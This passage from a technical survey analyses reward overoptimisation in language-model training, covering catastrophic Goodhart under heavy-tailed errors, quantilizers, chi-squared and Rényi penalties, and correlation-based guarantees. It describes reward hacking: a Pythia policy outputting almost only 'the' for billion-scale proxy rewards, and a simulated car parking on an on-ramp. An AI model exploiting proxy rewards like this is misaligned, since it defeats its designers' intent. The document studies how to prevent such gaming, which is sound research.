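which is $d(\alpha-\beta d)$ with $\alpha = \sqrt2\,a$ and $\beta = 2b$. The jointly normal case is $b = 0$. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.117$, the gold reward peaks at 4.5 nats, where it is about one standard deviation above its starting level, and the whole gain is gone at 18 nats. Best-of-$n$ isn't exactly an exponential tilt, but it is close to one when rewards are normal.

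In this model the average error shifts by $(1-a)\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} + 2b\,\mathrm{KL}$. The second term is the linear growth that Mroueh assumed to explain the decline. It requires the gold reward to have a heavier lower tail than any sub-Gaussian variable, because a sub-Gaussian reward can't fall faster than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold rewards for four prompts, and all four distributions were skewed towards a longer lower tail. However, four prompts are not much evidence, and skew doesn't show how heavy the extreme tail is.

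The curve has a different shape when $a$ and $b$ have other signs. If $a$ is positive and $b$ is zero or negative, the gold reward keeps rising. If $a$ is negative, the gold reward falls from the start, and it later recovers if $b$ is also negative. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* found the same four patterns. The 2026 paper stresses that an imperfect proxy doesn't by itself determine the curve's shape.

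At small divergences the slope $a$ matters most, and an engineer can estimate it from ordinary responses. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings to predict how much optimising a fixed proxy will improve human judgements at small KL divergence. Predicting the peak is harder. If the relation between proxy and gold reward were quadratic, ordinary responses would be enough to estimate $b$ as well. But in the toy example with a garbled summary of probability 0.001, the true reward equals the proxy reward on the other 99.9% of responses. Ratings of those responses would suggest that optimisation is safe at any KL divergence, although the true reward peaks at about 0.4 nats.

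## Why KL constraints fail when reward errors have heavy tails

The KL bounds for unbounded errors all assume that some exponential of the reward error has a finite average under the reference policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that without this assumption, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, while its true reward is no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

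### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

A quantity $g$ is heavy-tailed if $P(g>x)$ decays more slowly than any exponential, meaning that $\exp(\lambda x)\,P(g>x)$ goes to infinity as $x$ does, for every positive $\lambda$. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and so is the lognormal distribution, even though all its moments are finite.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution $Q$ over the real numbers with a finite mean, any $M$ and any $\delta>0$, there is a distribution $P$ with a mean above $M$ and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)<\delta$ (Theorem 1). If $Q$ is light-tailed, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the mean of $P$, which approaches the mean of $Q$ as the divergence goes to zero (Theorem 2). Theorem 2 also follows from the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

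To prove Theorem 1, Kwa and colleagues put a total probability of $c/t$ on values above $t$, for some constant $c$. This adds at least about $c$ to the mean, however large $t$ is. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(g>t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed $g$, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. For an exponential tail, the logarithm equals $t$, so the divergence stays near $c$ nats.

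Theorem 3 extends this to language models, using the facts that each new token extends the text and that the reward depends only on the finished response. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean under the reference policy, then for any $M$ and $\delta>0$ there is a policy with average proxy reward above $M$ and average KL divergence per token below $\delta$. The proof reweights whole responses according to their reward and then derives the token probabilities from the reweighted distribution. The KL divergence over whole responses is the sum of the token-level divergences, so it is also below $\delta$.

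Their corollary combines these results to show that if the true reward is light-tailed but the errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, there is a sequence of policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero while their proxy reward goes to infinity. The true reward of these policies approaches a level no higher than the reference policy's.

### A Pareto error

Suppose the error has a Pareto distribution under the reference policy, with $P(\varepsilon>x)=x^{-a}$ for $x\ge 1$. Its mean, $a/(a-1)$, is finite only if the tail index $a$ is above 1. Choose a threshold $t$ and raise the probability of errors above it from $t^{-a}$ to $t^{-1/2}$, keeping the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged.

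Errors above $t$ average $at/(a-1)$, so these responses alone contribute $a\sqrt t/(a-1)$ to the average error. With $p=t^{-a}$ and $q=t^{-1/2}$, the KL divergence is

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p} \;<\; \Big(a-\tfrac12\Big)\frac{\log t}{\sqrt t},$$

because the second term on the left is negative. The right-hand side goes to zero as $t$ grows. The table shows the case $a=3$, where the error has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75. It also assumes that the true reward is sub-Gaussian with constant $\sigma$.

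| Threshold t | Trained probability of an error above t | Shift in average error | KL (nats) | Largest possible change in true reward | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^2$ | 0.1 | 14.9 | 1.06 | 1.45σ | $10^4$ |
| $10^4$ | 0.01 | 150 | 0.22 | 0.66σ | $10^8$ |
| $10^6$ | 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.034 | 0.26σ | $10^{12}$ |
| $10^8$ | 0.0001 | 15,000 | 0.0045 | 0.09σ | $10^{16}$ |

For the policy in the last row, one in 10,000 responses has an enormous reward error, and otherwise the policy behaves like the reference policy. Someone who read a few hundred of its responses would probably not notice any difference between the two policies.

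The true-reward column uses the earlier floor of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The proxy reward rises by about 15,000, but the true reward can hardly rise or fall.

This is true only because we assumed that the true reward is light-tailed. Suppose instead that the true reward is $-\varepsilon/2$, so that the largest errors fall on the worst responses. The proxy reward is then $\varepsilon/2$. The policy in the last row gains 7,500 in proxy reward and loses 7,500 in true reward, and its KL divergence is still 0.0045 nats.

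### The same error under tighter constraints

If training changes the probability of a set of responses from $p$ to $q$ and leaves their relative probabilities alone, the chi-squared divergence is $(q-p)^2/(p(1-p))$. A chi-squared budget $B$ therefore allows $q$ to be at most $p+\sqrt{Bp(1-p)}$. For the Pareto error this is roughly $\sqrt B\,t^{-a/2}$, and the average error shifts by about

$$\sqrt B\,\frac{a}{a-1}\,t^{\,1-a/2}.$$

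When $a>2$, the variance is finite and the shift shrinks as the policy targets more extreme errors (larger $t$). With $a=3$ and $B=1$, the shift is 0.15 at $t=100$ and 0.015 at $t=10{,}000$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, no policy with this budget can shift the average error by more than $\sqrt{0.75}\approx 0.87$. When $a<2$, the variance is infinite and the shift grows with $t$. With $a=1.5$ and the same budget, it reaches about 300 at $t=10^8$. Catastrophic Goodhart can therefore also happen under a chi-squared budget, but only with much heavier tails than under a KL budget.

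If the density ratio is capped at $C$, the policy can put a probability of at most $C\,t^{-a}$ on errors above $t$, which shifts the average error by about $C\,\frac{a}{a-1}\,t^{1-a}$. This shift goes to zero as $t$ grows whenever $a>1$, which is the condition for the error to have a finite mean. For $a=1.5$ and $C=10$, the worst policy keeps only the tenth of responses with the largest errors, and the average error rises from 3 to 13.9.

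Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, solve the problem for Rényi budgets of any order $\alpha>1$. Unless the budget is large enough to put all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, the density ratio of the optimal policy is proportional to

$$\max(\hat r-s,\,0)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

for some cutoff $s$. At order 2, which corresponds to chi-squared, this is a straight line above the cutoff, whereas the KL solution is an exponential. Their result requires a finite average of $|\hat r|^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$, the same moment as in Hölder's inequality.

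They also bound the gain in reward when the reward's tails shrink at least as fast as $\exp(-x^\theta)$, up to scale, for some positive $\theta$. With $\theta<1$ this includes some heavy tails, but not the Pareto distribution. The bound doesn't go to zero as the divergence does, so it rules out an infinite gain but is of little use when the divergence is small.

A chi-squared constraint limits rare good responses as tightly as rare errors. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, training with a chi-squared divergence limit of 100 can raise that rate to only about 1%. Chi-squared constraints are therefore most useful when the reference policy is already good at the task.

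### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor had already proposed a method that caps the density ratio, called quantilization, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to maximising expected utility. A $q$-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ and picks one of them at random in proportion to its reference probability. The density ratio is $1/q$ on the actions it keeps and zero on the rest, apart from any action on the boundary. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times the reference policy's, for any non-negative cost function.

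Quantilizing also gives the most proxy reward of any policy with the same cap on the density ratio, as *when to use quantilization* explains. Under such a cap, a policy maximises proxy reward by raising the density ratio of the highest-scoring action to the cap, then that of the next highest, until the probabilities add up to one.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee. If the proxy never underestimates the true reward, and its average error under the reference policy is at most $k$, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus $k/q$. When the errors can be any size, the policy with the best guarantee of this kind is always a quantilizer. But if the proxy can also underestimate the true reward without limit, there is no guarantee, because large errors in opposite directions can cancel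 to give a small average. The earlier bound for capped density ratios avoids this problem by using the mean absolute deviation.

KL divergence is a misleading way to compare a quantilizer with the policies in the table. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of $\log 100\approx 4.6$ nats, about a thousand times that of the policy in the last row. Yet it can raise the average of the same Pareto error by at most 5.5, while the policy in the last row raises it by 15,000.

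Carey tested quantilizers that imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with faulty proxy rewards. In one, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot called Hopper for leaning forward, and an agent trained with PPO leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learning agents in all three tasks, but only the 0.01-quantilizer on Hopper did much better than imitating all the demonstrations. In a pinball game, the only task where Taylor's guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

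A quantilizer can also optimise so hard that it gains no true reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* models optimisation as keeping only responses with a proxy reward above a threshold, which is essentially what a quantilizer does. Theorem 5 assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, has a much heavier tail than the true reward, and is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed). As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to the reference average, because a very high score is almost always due to one extreme error and the response's true reward is no better than usual. Theorem 6 states that if the error is independent with a sufficiently light tail, and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward goes to infinity instead.

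Kwa and colleagues saw both patterns in a simulation of best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ up to 65,536. The true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, except when the error followed a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance. With normal errors, the true reward of the selected sample kept rising. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it peaked at an $n$ of around 100 to 1,000 in five of six cases and near the end of the range in the sixth. With Lévy errors, it never rose much above zero.

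*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limiting the amount of optimisation as a safety measure because it would restrict everything the system does and reduce performance too much. MIRI also notes that a quantilizer is only as safe as its reference distribution and does badly in repeated games. For example, if a quantilizer can make each of ten independent decisions up to 10 times more likely than under the reference distribution, some sequences can become $10^{10}$ times more likely.

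### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. They compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which estimates a power-law index from the largest values. The estimate should stabilise if the tail follows a power law.

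The Pythia model's rewards for random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's rewards for the Llama texts did too, and the Hill estimator did not stabilise on them. Starling's rewards for random tokens had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the plots didn't show clearly whether those tails were heavy or light. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because they come from a plausible reference policy.

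Samples provide little information about the extreme tail, so the team also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against a Llama average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Ordinary selection could gain far more with the same divergence. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out a better one.

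These tests measure the proxy reward because nobody can observe the error. If the proxy is light-tailed, the error is probably light-tailed too, since otherwise extreme errors would have to coincide with extreme true rewards of the opposite sign. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual, but it could happen if a few responses were disastrous and the reward model gave them ordinary scores. The proxy would then look light-tailed even though the error had a heavy upper tail. Optimisation wouldn't favour such responses unless their scores were high.

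Strictly speaking, a reward model with a limited context length has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed. In practice this bound may be too high to help. The Pareto calculation works the same way up to the largest error.

### Whether training would find these policies

The theorems prove that bad policies exist, but they don't show that training would find them. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the KL-penalised objective has no maximum, so no single policy is optimal. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to keep increasing both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, in which case the true reward might grow too.

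They are more pessimistic about training with a fixed KL budget, because nats used to make large errors more frequent can't also be used to raise the true reward. Take the Pareto error with $a=3$, an independent normal true reward with standard deviation 1, and a budget of 2 nats. A policy could use 1.5 nats to make errors above a million more frequent and 0.5 nats to raise the true reward by 1. Using that last 0.5 nats on the errors as well would raise the proxy reward by almost 20,000, so maximising the proxy drives the true reward back towards its starting level.

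Training would first have to find responses with such large errors. Under the reference policy, an error above $10^8$ has a probability of $10^{-24}$, so no training run would sample one by chance. If the policy reached such responses by gradually moving up the tail, their rewards would be so extreme that an engineer could easily flag them as outliers. The failure is therefore less worrying for current training methods than the theorems might suggest. It would be harder to catch if a future system worked out how to obtain an extreme reward without having tried it during training.

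Experiments with artificial rewards show that reinforcement learning can produce at least the basic pattern of this failure. Kwa and colleagues trained Pythia 1B with PPO on a proxy reward, which was a reward model's score, treated as the true reward, plus a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The algorithm adjusted its KL penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5. The policy first wrote reasonable text with too many "the"s, then later wrote almost nothing but "the" and received proxy rewards above a billion.

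Zhang and colleagues also had to create heavy tails artificially, because they found that common open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They raised the size of each proxy reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10. This stability may partly come from weaker optimisation, because they used a penalty coefficient of 1 throughout and Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so the higher-order penalties were stronger.

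In another experiment, they trained a policy to find meaningless token sequences that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores highly. The rewards developed a heavier upper tail under a KL penalty than under Rényi penalties. This tail appeared under the trained policy, whereas the theorems concern tails under the reference policy.

Clipping each reward to a fixed range can also prevent catastrophic Goodhart. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1. But clipping causes errors when the true reward is heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Clipping must also apply to each response, not to the average. If training instead maximises a bounded function of the average proxy reward, minus the KL divergence, a policy can push that function close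 to its upper limit with a few extreme responses. The policy can then improve the objective further only by moving back towards the reference policy.

### Light tails and independence

Theorem 4 gives conditions under which a weaker KL penalty always helps. Suppose the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, the true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. Then the average true reward under the optimal KL-penalised policy goes to infinity as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ goes to zero.

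Exponential tilting gives a short proof. Since $\exp(\hat r/\beta)=\exp(r/\beta)\exp(\varepsilon/\beta)$, tilting by the proxy reward tilts the true reward and the error separately when they are independent. The true reward then has the same distribution as if we had optimised it directly with the same $\beta$. The error adds to the KL divergence but does not reduce the true reward. Taking the limit $\beta \to 0$ requires the true reward and the error to have finite exponential moments of every order, because otherwise the objective has no maximum once $\beta$ is small enough.

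Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, true reward can fall even when the tails are light, as it does when the proxy is the negative of a normal true reward. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice, and they show that one natural way to weaken it doesn't work. Let the true reward be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. When it lies between −1 and 1, let the error be normal with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise let the error be zero. The error then averages zero at every level of true reward. But the highest proxy scores almost all come from the middle range, where the errors are, so the average true reward stays bounded as the threshold on the proxy rises. (They give its limit as 0, but it is actually 1, because a true reward near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold.)

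Dependence is also their preferred explanation for the falling gold rewards that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't cause a decline. They suggest that responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models they tested did not.

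## A chi-squared guarantee from the correlation of proxy and true reward

A chi-squared constraint limits the shift in average error whenever the error has finite variance, even if its tails are too heavy for a KL constraint to do so. Applying that result requires knowing the variance of an error that nobody can observe. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, ICLR 2025) derives a guarantee from a more familiar quantity, the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy.

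### Two definitions of reward hacking

Researchers use "reward hacking" for cases where optimising a proxy leads to behaviour the designers didn't want. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw points out that this definition doesn't specify what makes a reward a reasonable proxy, or how badly a policy must do before it counts as hacking. For example, optimising the negative of the true reward lowers the true reward, but nobody would call the negative a proxy.

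A proxy is $\rho$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward, over responses drawn from the reference policy, is $\rho > 0$. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower average true reward than the reference policy. Overoptimisation can begin earlier, as soon as true reward starts to fall. *Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as a proxy, which works well under ordinary human driving. A car trained on average speed parks on the on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic moving fast but stops the drivers behind it from ever reaching their destinations.

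Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, had proposed a much stricter definition. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if, for any two policies, one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot always makes the same choice.

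If the robot can randomise, that second proxy becomes hackable too. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while one that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, earns 0.9 and 1.9. More generally, average reward is linear in a policy's probabilities, so each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, a small step along the proxy's direction and against the true reward's direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

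Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for policies that act over many steps. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it, when the set of policies contains an open set, two non-constant rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically. Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies if the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line. But a language model's probabilities vary continuously, so almost every learned reward is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest asking when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation, which is the question Laidlaw and colleagues address.

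### The guarantee and its proof

Standardise both rewards so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy:

$$z = \frac{r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat z = \frac{\hat r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r]}{\hat\sigma}.$$

Now regress the proxy on the true reward, which gives $\hat z = \rho z + e$. Under the reference policy, the residual $e$ has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. By the chi-squared inequality, its average under the trained policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}$. Averaging the regression equation under the trained policy and rearranging gives Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies*:

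$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r]}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}\right).$$

This is again the decomposition into proxy gain and error shift. If we rescale the true reward by $\rho\hat\sigma/\sigma$, the reward error is $\hat\sigma e$ plus a constant, and the second term bounds the error shift.

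To maximise the right-hand side, an engineer can maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the standard deviation of the rescaled error. It is $0.87\hat\sigma$ for a correlation of 0.5, $0.6\hat\sigma$ for 0.8 and $0.31\hat\sigma$ for 0.95. The bound is zero at the reference policy, so the policy that maximises the bound can't have a lower true reward than the reference policy.

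For any given policy, the bound rises with $\rho$ despite the factor $1/\rho$, because the chi-squared inequality also limits the proxy gain to at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. The guaranteed gain is therefore at most $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is $0.5\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for a correlation of 0.8 and $0.27\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for 0.5.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation. One way to derive it is to regress in the other direction, $z = \rho\hat z + e'$. The residual $e'$ is uncorrelated with the proxy, so the part of the density ratio that is linear in the proxy can't shift its average. If the proxy gain is $m$ standard deviations, that part accounts for $m^2$ of the chi-squared divergence, and the true gain is at least

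$$\rho m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)-m^2}$$

standard deviations. This bound is tighter, but both bounds reach zero at the same point, when $m^2 = (1-\rho^2)\chi^2$. The improvement therefore never turns a failed guarantee into a successful one.

### Improvements the guarantee misses

Maximising the bound may leave the policy unchanged. Lemma A.3 of *Correlated Proxies* shows that, for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

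Their construction is simple when the correlation is 0.5. There are two prompts, and the first is twice as common as the second. On the first prompt, the reference policy gives a good and a bad answer equally often, and on the second it always gives the same answer. These three outcomes are equally likely, and have the following rewards:

| Outcome | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, good answer | 1 | 1 |
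| First prompt, bad answer | −1 | 0 |
| Second prompt | 0 | −1 |

A policy that always gives the good answer raises the average true reward from 0 to 0.67 and the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.33. In standard deviations, the true gain is 0.82, but the bound is −0.60.

The bound fails here because much of the proxy's variation is between prompts, and a policy can't change how often people ask each question. Subtracting each prompt's average reward before computing the correlation corrects this. In single-turn RLHF, the subtraction leaves every gain unchanged, so the theorem still holds. In the example, it raises the correlation from 0.5 to 1 because the proxy ranks the two answers to the first prompt correctly. The bound then equals the true gain.

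With a single prompt and finitely many responses, a small improvement is always possible. The density ratio $1+k\hat z$ gives a proxy gain of $k$ and a chi-squared divergence of $k^2$, so the bound is positive for any small positive $k$.

### A test with normal rewards

Suppose the proxy and true rewards are jointly normal with correlation 0.8, and exponential tilting raises the average proxy reward by $m$ standard deviations. The average true reward then rises by $0.8m$ standard deviations, the KL divergence is $m^2/2$, and the chi-squared divergence is $\exp(m^2)-1$. The table compares the actual gain with the two lower bounds.

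| Proxy gain m | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Actual true gain | Theorem 5.1 | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 1.34 | 0.89 | 5.0 | 1.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 53.6 | 1.60 | −3.0 | −2.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8,100 | 2.40 | −64 | −52 |
| 4.47 | 10 | $4.9\times10^8$ | 3.58 | −16,500 | −13,200 |

The guarantee disappears at 0.89 nats, although the true reward keeps rising however far the policy moves. With a correlation of 0.71, about what Wang and colleagues measured for their proxies, the guarantee disappears at 0.64 nats. The summarisation policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained had KL divergences of 3.8 nats or more, and those of Wang and colleagues ended between 112 and 261 nats. Under the same normality assumptions, a guarantee at 3.8 nats would require a correlation of 0.998, and one at 10 nats would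 require a correlation within about two parts in 100 million of 1.

So the theorem can't explain why ordinary RLHF runs improve the true reward. It covers every true reward with the assumed correlation, including one for which the proxy's errors lie exactly where the density ratio is largest. For normal rewards, that worst case is far from what actually happens.

If we also knew that the error had light tails, we could apply the KL inequality to the residual $e'$. For jointly normal rewards this gives a true gain of at least

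$$\rho m - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)},$$

which equals $0.2m$ here and stays positive at any KL divergence. This only works if the correlation is above 0.71 and the optimiser gets close to the maximum proxy gain for its KL divergence. PPO often doesn't.

Estimating a large chi-squared divergence is also difficult. In the last row of the table, the trained policy's median density ratio is about 22,000, but the average is 490 million, and half of that average comes from one in every 260,000 responses. A sample of a few thousand responses would usually give an estimate far too low, which would make the guarantee look better than it is.

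### Measuring the correlation

The correlation is an average over the reference policy's responses, so a small sample can easily miss a rare error that affects it. The earlier reward model overrates one response in 10,000 by 100 and makes no other mistakes. If the true reward has standard deviation 1 and the faulty response's true reward is average, the error's variance is about 1 and the correlation is 0.71. But a sample of 1,000 responses will probably miss the faulty one, in which case the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the implied penalty is zero.

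If training raises the faulty response's probability to 0.05, the proxy reward rises by 4.99 and the true reward doesn't change. With the correct correlation, the penalty is also 4.99, so the theorem guarantees a gain of zero, which matches the actual change. With the estimated correlation, the theorem would appear to guarantee a true gain of 4.99.

If the faulty response had a probability of one in 100 million, the correct correlation would be 0.99995, yet a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.72 nats could produce that response 5% of the time. That policy's chi-squared divergence would be about 250,000, so a chi-squared penalty with the correct weight of 0.01 would again cancel the whole proxy gain.

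Estimating the correlation requires some evidence about the true reward. Lemma A.8 of *Correlated Proxies* shows that if the reward model's mean squared error is at most $\epsilon$ times the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least $1-\epsilon$. The same argument gives a stronger bound of $\sqrt{1-\epsilon}$, which guarantees a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.64 when $\epsilon = 0.36$. But measuring the mean squared error requires true rewards for some responses, and RLHF normally collects only comparisons.

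Repeated human ratings can partly solve this problem. Suppose a rating is the true reward plus a random mistake, and different people's mistakes are independent of each other and of the proxy. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.49, and the proxy correlates at 0.56 with a single rating, the correlation between proxy and true reward is $0.56/\sqrt{0.49} = 0.8$. In practice, raters may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and a reward model trained on their judgements would probably learn it. The shared bias would then be counted as part of the true reward, and the calculation would overestimate the correlation.

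Accuracy on held-out comparisons gives another estimate of the correlation. If the two rewards are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.8 means that the proxy ranks about 80% of random pairs correctly. Without normality, this conversion can fail, because a huge error on one response in 10,000 barely changes pairwise accuracy but can greatly reduce the correlation.

Liu and colleagues write that there is currently no principled method for choosing the correlation. They trained policies with several assumed correlations and kept the value whose policy had the best worst-case reward. They chose 0.4 for RLHF and 0.9 for a simulated diabetes patient. Because these values are tuning parameters, they don't measure how good the proxies were. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned their penalty weight, and judged the results by a stand-in for the true reward.

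### The policy that a chi-squared penalty favours

The chi-squared-penalised objective, written with the density ratio, is

$$\max_{w\ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\hat r] - \beta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]-1\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w]=1.$$

Introduce a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ for the constraint. Each response then contributes $w\hat r-\beta w^2-\nu w$, a parabola in $w$ with its peak at $(\hat r-\nu)/(2\beta)$. If the peak is at a negative value, the best allowed choice is zero. The optimal density ratio is therefore

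$$w(y) = \frac{\max(\hat r(y)-\nu,\ 0)}{2\beta},$$

with $\nu$ set so that the probabilities add up to one. This is the straight line with a cutoff that Zhang and colleagues derived for Rényi divergence of order 2. As long as no reward is more than $2\beta$ below the average, nothing is cut off and $w = 1+(\hat r-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\hat r])/(2\beta)$.

Theorem 5.1 penalises the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Penalising the divergence itself would give the same best policy for a given divergence, but a different relation between the penalty's weight and the final divergence.

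The table compares this policy with the exponential tilt that has the same average proxy reward, assuming the proxy reward is normally distributed. It shows how much more often than the reference policy each one gives a response whose proxy reward is five standard deviations above the mean.

| Rise in average proxy reward | Density ratio at +5, exponential tilt | Density ratio at +5, chi-squared-optimal | Chi-squared, exponential tilt | Chi-squared, chi-squared-optimal |
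|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 2,980 | 60 | 53.6 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 36,300 | 920 | 8,100 | 215 |

The chi-squared-optimal policy gives far less weight to extreme scores than an exponential tilt does. It compensates by removing low-scoring responses entirely, whereas the tilt only makes them rarer. To raise the average score by two standard deviations, the chi-squared-optimal policy removes 87% of what the reference policy would write.

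The smaller chi-squared divergence also extends the guarantee slightly. With a correlation of 0.8, Theorem 5.1 now guarantees an improvement in true reward until the proxy has risen by 1.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.34 for the exponential tilt. The new limit corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.2 nats. The largest gain in true reward that the theorem can guarantee for any policy is 0.47 standard deviations, and the policy with that guarantee actually gains 0.98.

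The difference between the two policies is much larger in the toy example with three summaries, where the garbled one has a reference probability of 0.001. Exponential tilting could raise the average true reward from 1.40 to at most 1.69. With a chi-squared penalty and $\beta\approx 0.2$, the optimal policy never writes the plain summary. It writes the careful summary 99.3% of the time and the garbled one 0.7% of the time. Its average true reward is 1.99, out of a maximum of 2.

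This example favours chi-squared divergence because the good response is common and the bad one is rare. A weaker chi-squared penalty still leads to overoptimisation. At $\beta = 0.005$, the garbled summary makes up 20% of the output and the true reward has fallen to 1.60.

### Policies that act over many steps

So far each policy has written one response and received one reward. In the traffic simulator, a policy acts thousands of times, and each action affects the situations it meets later. The occupancy measure describes where such a policy spends its time. For a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives later steps less weight,

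$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\ a_t=a\}\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. These weights add up to one, and a policy's discounted average reward is the average of $r(s,a)$ under $\mu_\pi$. The proof of Theorem 5.1 therefore works unchanged if we replace the two policies' response distributions with their occupancy measures. *Correlated Proxies* states the theorem in this general form.

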